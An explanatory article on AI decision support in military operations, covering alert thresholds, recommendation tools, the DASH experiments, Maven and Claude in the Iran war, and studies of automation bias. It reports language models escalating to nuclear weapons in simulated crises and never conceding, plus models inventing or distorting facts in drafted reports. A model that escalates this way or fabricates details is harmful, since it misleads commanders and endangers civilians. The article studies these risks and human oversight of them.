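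The same applies to the 10,000 ships. Suppose the staff can check only 100 of the 209 alerts a day and pick them at random. They will find between four and five of the ten hostile ships, although the detector flagged nine or ten. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a stricter threshold that wrongly flags 0.9% of innocent ships would give about 99 alerts. The staff could check them all and find nine hostile ships. The detector misses more hostile ships at the stricter threshold, but the staff find about twice as many. Sorting the alerts by score and checking the highest first would have much the same effect.

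### Four remedies and their price

**Graded alerts** work because each response has its own probability threshold. If a missed saboteur costs €2 million and a radio call costs €100 of staff time, a call is worthwhile above a probability of 0.005%, assuming it would stop the sabotage. If a call stops the sabotage only one time in 100, the threshold rises to 0.5%, which is still below the 1% for sending an aircraft. The missile conferences followed this principle, since a discussion among duty officers costs much less than putting aircraft in the air.

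In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested graded and plain alarms on 44 students in a similar simulated plant. Every version gave 68 alerts, of which about 29 signalled real faults. With plain alarms, students responded to 38 alerts. When the system divided the alerts into 16 alarms for likely faults and 52 weaker warnings, they responded to all 16 alarms but only 12 of the warnings. They took fewer needless actions but did not miss significantly fewer faults. About 15 of the real faults were among the weaker warnings, and students would have ignored about 12 of those faults if they chose which warnings to respond to at random.

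When warnings had a further grade, students responded to only one of the 34 weakest, although about six of those were real. A designer who adds a low grade should therefore assume that nobody will act on it unless someone is assigned to.

**Confirmation by a different type of sensor** gave the largest gain in precision in the ship example, but it also doubled the misses, and waiting for it causes delay. For the *Corvina*, another satellite pass could take hours, and the cable might be cut by then. Commanders can reduce the harm from this delay by taking a small, reversible step while they wait, as the bomber crews did when they started their engines without taking off. At sea, the officer could radio the ship and have the patrol aircraft's crew get ready. Systems should also let one very strong detection trigger an alert without confirmation, because otherwise an enemy could block all alerts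 by blinding one sensor.

**Grouping related alerts** reduces the number of decisions without discarding any data. If jamming makes 150 ships report false positions, the officer needs one alert about jamming, not 150 about ships. Waiting 15 minutes to collect related reports could delay the alert by 15 minutes. Sending the first report at once and attaching the others later avoids most of that delay. The more serious risk is that the officer dismisses the whole group while a saboteur hides among the jammed ships. Some cyber security centres group weak alerts about one person or computer into a risk score and notify analysts only when the score is high enough. This can expose a patient intruder but may miss a single-step attack.

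Grouping alerts is safer than suppressing them with a permanent rule such as "ignore this ferry". *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions build up and persist in cyber security teams' rules. Each exception can let a real threat pass unseen, so each should have an expiry date.

**Stating probabilities** causes no delay and tells a commander more than a red light does. "About one in 20 ships like this is hostile" lets an officer weigh the costs that night. But displaying a number may not change what people do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used Caskade, a decision aid that recommended actions under collision regulations. Showing them its confidence in each recommendation did not change how often they followed its advice, how safe the outcomes were, or how much they trusted it. The chemical plant students did respond to coloured grades, but they had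 practised on 100 containers with feedback after every mistake. Officers may need similar practice before a probability means much to them.

The number also has to be right, which requires a record of how earlier alerts turned out. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that faulty equipment produced false messages perhaps two or three times a year. They could not be more precise because nobody had kept a record until June 1980.

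## Recommending a response

After an alert about the *Corvina*, the officer on watch has to choose between a radio call, a drone, a patrol aircraft and a cutter. Software can help by calculating the best option from rules and numbers people have entered, or by using a language model to write advice in ordinary English. A calculation usually fails because a rule or number is missing or wrong, and it fails the same way each time until someone fixes it. A language model can give different advice when asked the same question twice.

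### Calculating from stated rules

The simplest recommendation is a ranked list. Someone chooses the factors that make a target important and gives each a weight, and the software adds up the scores. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven's users can produce lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

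The next step is to match the items on the list to the aircraft, weapons or sensors available. Suppose that while the *Corvina* sits above the data cable, a tanker slows down near a gas pipeline. The command has one patrol aircraft and one drone, with these chances of arriving in time to see what each ship is doing:

| | *Corvina* | Tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol aircraft | 90% | 80% |
| Drone | 70% | 10% |

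Sending the aircraft to the *Corvina* looks best, because 90% is the highest figure in the table. But the drone will then almost certainly reach the tanker too late, so on average this plan checks 1.0 ships in time. Sending the drone to the *Corvina* and the aircraft to the tanker checks 1.5. The software looks for the pairing with the highest total of

value of checking the ship × chance of arriving in time.

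People set the value of each check. If checking the *Corvina* matters more than 3.5 times as much as checking the tanker, the aircraft should go to the *Corvina* after all. An officer who doesn't know which values the software used can't tell whether its answer reflects the commander's priorities.

Several weapons can also attack one target. If each has a chance *p* of destroying it and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is

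1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

With *p* at 70%, two weapons give a 91% chance of success and three give 97%. The third adds so little that the software will usually assign it to another target. But if all three use the same wrong coordinates, they will fail together, and the calculation will have overstated the chance of success.

A course of action is a longer plan that sets out who does what, when and with what support. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team developing its battle management system, gives the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions. He explained that each route has its own risks and needs different help, such as refuelling or suppression of air defences (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Planning software can try many combinations, discard those that break a rule, such as a limit on fuel or time, and offer a few of those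 that remain.

The software can only apply the rules it has. In one Air Force experiment, it could pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Developers can fix such an error permanently by adding a weather rule, but only if someone notices the error and the weather data are current.

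### Drafting advice and reports with a language model

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of a word. It can work with material that nobody has turned into rules, such as a commander's written orders or a long intelligence report. It can also produce false statements or leave out important facts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) adds that a model cannot detect on its own whether relevant context is missing.

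The most dangerous errors may be small ones. Suppose the records show that the *Corvina* stopped broadcasting at 02:10 and slowed above the cable shortly before 03:00. A drafted report might read, "The ship has been loitering over the cable since 02:10." The ship, the cable and the time all come from the records, but the report describes most of an hour of loitering when there were only a few minutes.

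The wording of a question also affects the answer. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models generally took more risks when a scenario described possible losses than when it described possible gains. An officer who asks how to avoid losing the cable might therefore get riskier advice than one who asks how to keep it working.

Designers can combine the two methods by having a language model turn a commander's request into rules, from which other software calculates a plan. If the commander writes "stay clear of the fishing fleet" and the model drops that phrase, the software will calculate the best plan without accounting for the fleet. Showing the commander the list of rules before the calculation starts would make the omission easier to spot.

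The US Marine Corps has moved away from free text for routine reports. According to *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026), its units have had to enter structured data into a Maven tool called ODIN since 7 July 2026, and the tool automatically combines the entries on a dashboard. Adding up entries leaves less room for invention than summarising hundreds of written reports, though a wrong entry still produces a wrong total. A form with no box for doubts can also lose a useful one, such as a patrol's impression that a village was unusually quiet.

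### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public comparison of people and AI tools at this work comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), held in Las Vegas in 2025. In the second sprint, six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools for them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools.

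Decisions in the first sprint were reportedly seven times faster, with no increase in mistakes. The figures for the next two sprints come from official releases and from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who gave the times and option counts for DASH 2. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported his account.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
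|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon system for each target | Plan a whole course of action |
| Time without AI | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time with AI | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Number of options | 3 without AI, 10 with it | No comparable count published |
| Workable options without AI | Similar to the software's share | 48% |
| Workable options with AI | 70% in one case, which one adjustment would have raised above 90% | 97% for the best tool |

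According to the official release on DASH 2, the machines also generated 30 times more options than people did, and two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, so the release's figures and the general's are probably counts of different things. An officer who checked one option a minute would need five hours to check 300.

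Checking also reduces the gain in speed. By the general's figures, the software was 120 times faster. If an officer spends a minute checking each plan, the software's ten plans take about ten minutes and the crew's three take 19. The software is then less than twice as fast, though it still offers more plans to choose from.

General Claude said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The mistakes were subtle, such as using an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, and so harder to catch than absurd ones. He blamed the two-week development schedule and expected more time to reduce the errors.

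The DASH 3 result is the most impressive, but it compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance. The official account omits the other tools' scores, the best crew's score, who judged the plans, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Even if 97% of plans are workable, a batch of ten has a 26% chance of containing at least one unworkable plan, if the errors are independent.

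Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the tasks included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange radio signal. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents, and some forgot or misremembered the details. The best tool's developers, meanwhile, had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the guidance so that their software could use them.

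The stress and unfamiliar problems seem a fair test, since a war would bring both. The carefully prepared data are less realistic, because staff may not have time to clean up a spreadsheet that arrives during an attack. Staff also had to account for weather by hand, since the simulation could not fully include its effects. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but that none of the industry tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out.

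First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. In a 2026 sprint in the same series, a Space Force officer led a crew alongside Air Force battle managers, according to Edwards (2026) in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The Air Force's research laboratory said workload data supported the idea that both services face similar decision problems.

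### Speed and scale in the war with Iran

Maven's largest known test was the war with Iran. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. The pace was higher in the first 24 hours, with 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

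Stanley told a Palantir conference in March that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated a course of action for it.

The 13,000 figure measures output, but it doesn't show how many of the targets Maven proposed, how many the military would have struck without it, or how many were correct. The White House's count, which Klare cites, includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. The White House described all the targets as legitimate, but The New York Times and other news organisations reported damage to civilian facilities, and the school in Minab was hit on the first day.

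At half an hour per target, checking 342 targets a day would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff can check fixed sites before a war begins, but not mobile launchers or other targets that appear during the fighting.

The earlier comparison between 20 Maven users and the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000 people concerns staffing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the gain as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but needing fewer people does not prove that each target takes less time. We can't confirm the staffing ratio from the war with Iran without knowing how many people worked on those 13,000 targets.

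Shashank Joshi of The Economist raises a more basic objection, summarised in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). He argues that Maven provides "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. Software can perfectly maximise the value of targets destroyed even if the values assigned to them are wrong, which is a familiar weakness of optimisation. Destroying any number of radar stations doesn't prove that Iran's leaders will agree to American terms.

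### Conflicting accounts of Claude's role

The disagreement over Claude's part in the Minab strike extends to the whole campaign. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, The Washington Post reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It attributed this to two people. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

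Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. The New York Times reported that Claude only helps to identify points of interest. Defense One, relying on Joshi, describes it as a sophisticated interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. The article also points out that Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model.

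Both versions could be partly true, as with the word "recommended" in the Minab reports. If an officer typed, "Show me the most important air defence sites near the coast," Claude could turn this into a database search and present the results without adding any sites. It would then be accurate to say both that Maven, with Claude, had suggested targets and that Claude had created none. It would also matter who or what decided the order. Officers could inspect the ranking if it came from a formula with published weights, but if Claude judged the sites' importance from text, the ranking might change with the wording of the request.

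CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed Claude's use in the first days of the war, but the Pentagon had not then explained exactly how it was using the model. Anthropic may not know how the Pentagon was using it. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike. Amodei added that the use did not break the company's policies, because a person makes the final decision.

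### Language models in simulated crises

Advice on how to respond to a rival power is harder to check than a plan for a patrol flight, because nobody can calculate the right answer. Researchers have therefore tested language models in simulated crises. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, five models each controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and occasionally to nuclear attack.

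In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

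| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

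To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, points out that these replacements caused two of the three all-out wars, both of which the totals count against GPT-5.2. The criticism is fair, and Payne's paper acknowledges the two accidents. But in one of those games, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident escalated to all-out war.

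The game may also be a poor guide to how models would advise a real commander. The models played leaders, one of whom was inclined to take risks, in a contest that had to have a winner. They may also have imitated the thrillers and war-game reports in their training data, in which crises are rarely resolved through quiet talks. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticises the alarming headlines about such experiments, but calls Payne's work thoughtful and more careful than most of the coverage.

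Many simulations also lack a human comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues provided one for a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. However, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* found that models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions about geopolitical scenarios. The models could instead negotiate or match the other side's move, and these options may explain much of the difference from Payne's games.

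*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions instead of long games. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

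The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once would not know that the next answer might have been the opposite. Consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious, however, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

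The answers also varied with the country being advised. Overall, 31% were nuclear when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. Elbaum and Panter report that in an earlier test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. That test covered military force and diplomacy more broadly and used older models, so a result about one type of crisis may not apply to another.

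Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed answer options omit common diplomatic steps, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models wrote were combinations of the listed options or added conditions to them. The study had no human answers for comparison, and its results apply only to the model versions tested.

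Users can change these tendencies. Elbaum and Panter reran part of the 2024 war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The average escalation score fell by 48% when they lowered the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words, from 1 to 0.01. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

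The results suggest that careless settings caused some of the escalation, but the evidence is limited. The study tested one small model ten times per setting and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model told to de-escalate might also advise giving way when a firm response would have prevented a war. Lower temperature makes answers more repeatable, but the 2025 benchmark found large differences between models even at temperature zero.

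### What a usable recommendation must show

An officer can only judge a recommendation by seeing what it rests on and what the software rejected. For the *Corvina*, a screen that reads "Send patrol aircraft, 90%" is close to useless, because the 90% could be the chance that the ship is hostile or the chance that the aircraft arrives in time. A usable version would include the following:

| What to show | Example | Error it can expose |
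|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transponder silent since 02:10; slowed above the cable just before three; coastguard record of loitering last month, with links to the originals | A fact that a language model invented or exaggerated |
| Age | Satellite image from 02:50; cutter's status last updated five hours ago | A plan based on a ship or crew that is no longer available |
| Alternatives | Call by radio now; send the drone; send the aircraft to the tanker instead; wait | A good option that a wrong rule or value ruled out |
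| Confidence | 67% likely to be hostile, or 9% without the coastguard record; 90% chance that the aircraft arrives in time | Confusing a plan that will probably work with a suspicion that is probably right |

The links must lead to the original records, since a language model's summary may repeat the model's own mistake. The software should measure the age of each record from the time of the observation, as with the building records in Minab. For each alternative, it should also state what would make that alternative the better choice, for example "send the aircraft to the *Corvina* if checking it matters more than 3.5 times as much as checking the tanker". A commander can judge whether that condition holds without understanding the algorithm.

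A stated confidence level needs the most care when the advice comes from a language model, because the number may only sound plausible. It is safer to run the same request several times and show how often the answers agree, although a model can repeat the same mistake every time. If four answers recommend sending the aircraft and one recommends a radio call because the ship may have an engine fault, the officer should see the fifth answer too.

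## Reviewing recommendations without over-relying on them

Even with the evidence and alternatives on the screen, an officer can trust a recommendation too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting output that deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by sending the only patrol aircraft after a trawler that the software has mistaken for the *Corvina*. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because no alert came. If the *Corvina* broadcasts a false position, for example, a rule that flags silent ships will not raise an alert, and an officer who relies on it may not check the radar.

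Errors of omission are harder to review because nothing appears on the screen to question. War on the Rocks describes a similar problem in targeting. A commander who sees several plausible targets may give too much weight to the one the software recommends, but cannot consider a target that the software filtered out. Spot checks can easily miss omissions too. In the first ship-track example, the software did not flag 9,712 tracks, ten of which were real cases. An analyst who examined 100 of those tracks at random would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Reports that don't depend on the software, such as a call from a fishing boat, may be a better way to discover what it misses.

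The share of recommendations that people accept doesn't show whether they are accepting wrong ones or rejecting right ones. Approving 99% of them is reasonable if 99% are right, but reckless if only 80% are. Researchers can tell the difference in experiments because they know which recommendations were wrong.

### Cadets and civilians at West Point

The most direct test on future officers took place in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

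Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft obscured. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden. Participants gave a first answer, which stood in about one round in nine because they received no advice. In the other rounds, they received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

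| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice from the AI (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

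The figures of 14% and 23% alone could mean that cadets were either less gullible or more stubborn. The switches towards wrong advice show that they were less gullible, at least in the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against the guide.

The gap may be wider than it appears in the table, because only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the civilians about 35%. But the civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they were comparing people who could mostly do the task with people who mostly could not.

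Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but their own numbers make this doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of them, there should be about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right, received the same answer from the AI and kept it. Counting those as rejections of right advice would greatly inflate the 44.4% figure. The experiment provides good evidence about following wrong advice, but little evidence about how often people reject right advice.

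The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The description hardly affected the civilians.

The choice of participants and task also limits the study. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and a sample from 2025 might have behaved differently. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. The researchers acknowledge that the study cannot show that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its cadets as well as training them. The study did not test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had missed.

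The advice was also wrong about half the time, which no army would accept from a real system. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) similarly said that people review an AI agent's output less critically as it proves useful. Cadets who resisted such unreliable advice might therefore be less alert to the rare mistakes of a more accurate system.

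### Experiments with other groups

The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, reported by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among people who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

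The curve suggests that a short introductory course could make officers rely on software more, but it doesn't prove this. It includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, and it compares different people instead of following the same people through training. The sample also had few real experts. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

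For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software rather than human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that a single study has clear limits.

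This result shows that participants marked down advice because it came from a machine, but not whether they approved the right number of strikes. If they trusted the human officers' recommendations too much, their caution towards the software may have been the better response.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found that AI labels had no significant effect on how often trainee officers in Australia chose correctly whether to shoot. The 81 trainees played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each 20-second clip, a person appeared, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The clips had correct AI labels, incorrect ones or none.

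Trainees might have benefited from help in some clips. In clear footage of a figure in military clothing, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% when the person carried a rifle, but 32% when the person carried an unusually shaped camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions in that series of clips, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The second round, with blurred footage, had 27 participants and about 108 decisions for each type of label, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

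In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The survey measured what officers said about hypothetical systems, and an officer who expresses distrust in a questionnaire may still accept a ranked list during a night shift.

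How much people rely on software seems to depend on whether they can judge the case themselves and how serious a mistake would be. The Australians said labels influenced them more in blurred footage, Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and the Israelis were most wary of software when civilian lives were at risk. These studies don't support a general claim that soldiers defer to machines or resist them, and none of the experiments tested how people review targets late in a long shift, after checking many others.

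### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

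According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only minutes to decide. The crew misread or misreported the data while expecting an attack, and do not seem to have considered the system's answer and dismissed it. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on what others told him. Telling this crew to trust the computer more might have achieved little, but displaying the word "climbing" on the captain's screen might have led him to hold fire.

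In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air defence batteries made the opposite mistake. On 23 March one misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units' established practice of favouring the automated settings made it worse.

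The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile aimed at the battery.

A general instruction to trust software less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner, because the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to believe their own ship's data. Both crews needed a fast check from a separate source. On the *Vincennes*, a second person could have read the altitude twice, ten seconds apart. Checking was harder for the battery that hit the Tornado, because it lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

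### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation that people approved targets with almost no review after software had picked them concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The two outlets also reported that the army knew that about one identification in ten was wrong.

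The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, call the initial reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. *Black Box Warfare* still refers to reports of 20-second reviews, in a passage that a reader quoted below Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

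Parts of these accounts could be compatible. Commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence, and some officers could then have spent only seconds on each name. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final confirmation if an analyst had already studied the person's file, but not if that was the only human check. No public record of review times settles the question.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the list would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 shifts. A military that says analysts examined every target independently could support its claim by publishing how many analysts did this work and for how long.

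If the officers did skim, the remedy depends on why. An officer who skims because the software has usually been right is showing automation bias, and better training or design might help. But +972 reported that commanders had given blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Kahn and colleagues point out that when an organisation instructs staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. An officer who follows such an instruction may already know that the software makes mistakes.

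### How much time a real check takes

In March 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that he also said AI could reduce work that had taken hours or even days to seconds. The two statements are hard to reconcile if the final decision includes a proper check. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At half an hour per target, checking would take 50 hours a year for the human-led process and 25 hours a day for the AI system.

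At the same rate, a list of 1,000 targets needs 500 analyst-hours. The table shows what happens if the list has to be ready within one shift.

| Staff and time | Analyst-hours | Time per target if they check all 1,000 | Targets checked at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 analysts, 8 hours | About 500 | 30 minutes | 1,000 |
| 31 analysts, 8 hours | About 250 | 15 minutes | 500 |
| 31 analysts, 4 hours | About 125 | 7.5 minutes | 250 |
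| 20 analysts, 8 hours | 160 | Just under 10 minutes | 320 |

The last row uses the size of the Maven targeting cell described earlier and assumes that its members do nothing else all day.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. A 30-minute check catches 80% of the errors, and a 15-minute check, which leaves out older images and public sources, catches 50%. With full staff, analysts find 16 errors and four remain. With half the staff, the result depends on what the commander gives up:

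- If analysts check a random half of the list properly and the force strikes everything else unchecked, they find eight errors and 12 remain.
- If they check the whole list quickly, they find ten and ten remain.
- If they first sort the list by risk, for instance by the age of the evidence, and the riskier half contains 16 of the errors, they find about 13 and seven remain.
- If they check a random half properly and the force strikes only those targets, about two errors remain among roughly 490 strikes.

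The catch rates are invented, but only the last option keeps the share of wrong strikes at about 0.4%, the same as with full staff. The others keep the same number of strikes but lead to more mistakes. A commander who loses half the analysts therefore has to choose between fewer strikes and a higher error rate, even with software that finds targets faster.

Hurried checking also wears people down. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review 82 exam answers graded by an AI, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, much like sorting targets by risk. The paper also cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power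 to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An exhausted analyst with 15 seconds per case may have the power to intervene but meet none of the other three.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Judging before seeing the advice** stops the software's answer from shaping the first impression. A 2021 experiment at Harvard University tested design features that made people think before relying on an AI, including one that asked for their own answer first. These features led to less over-reliance than showing explanations alone, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The West Point study can't show whether answering first helps, because all its participants did so.

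Forming an independent judgement on every target would take far too long, but an analyst can describe what recent images show without seeing the target's database label. Someone who did this for the Minab building might have noticed the playground.

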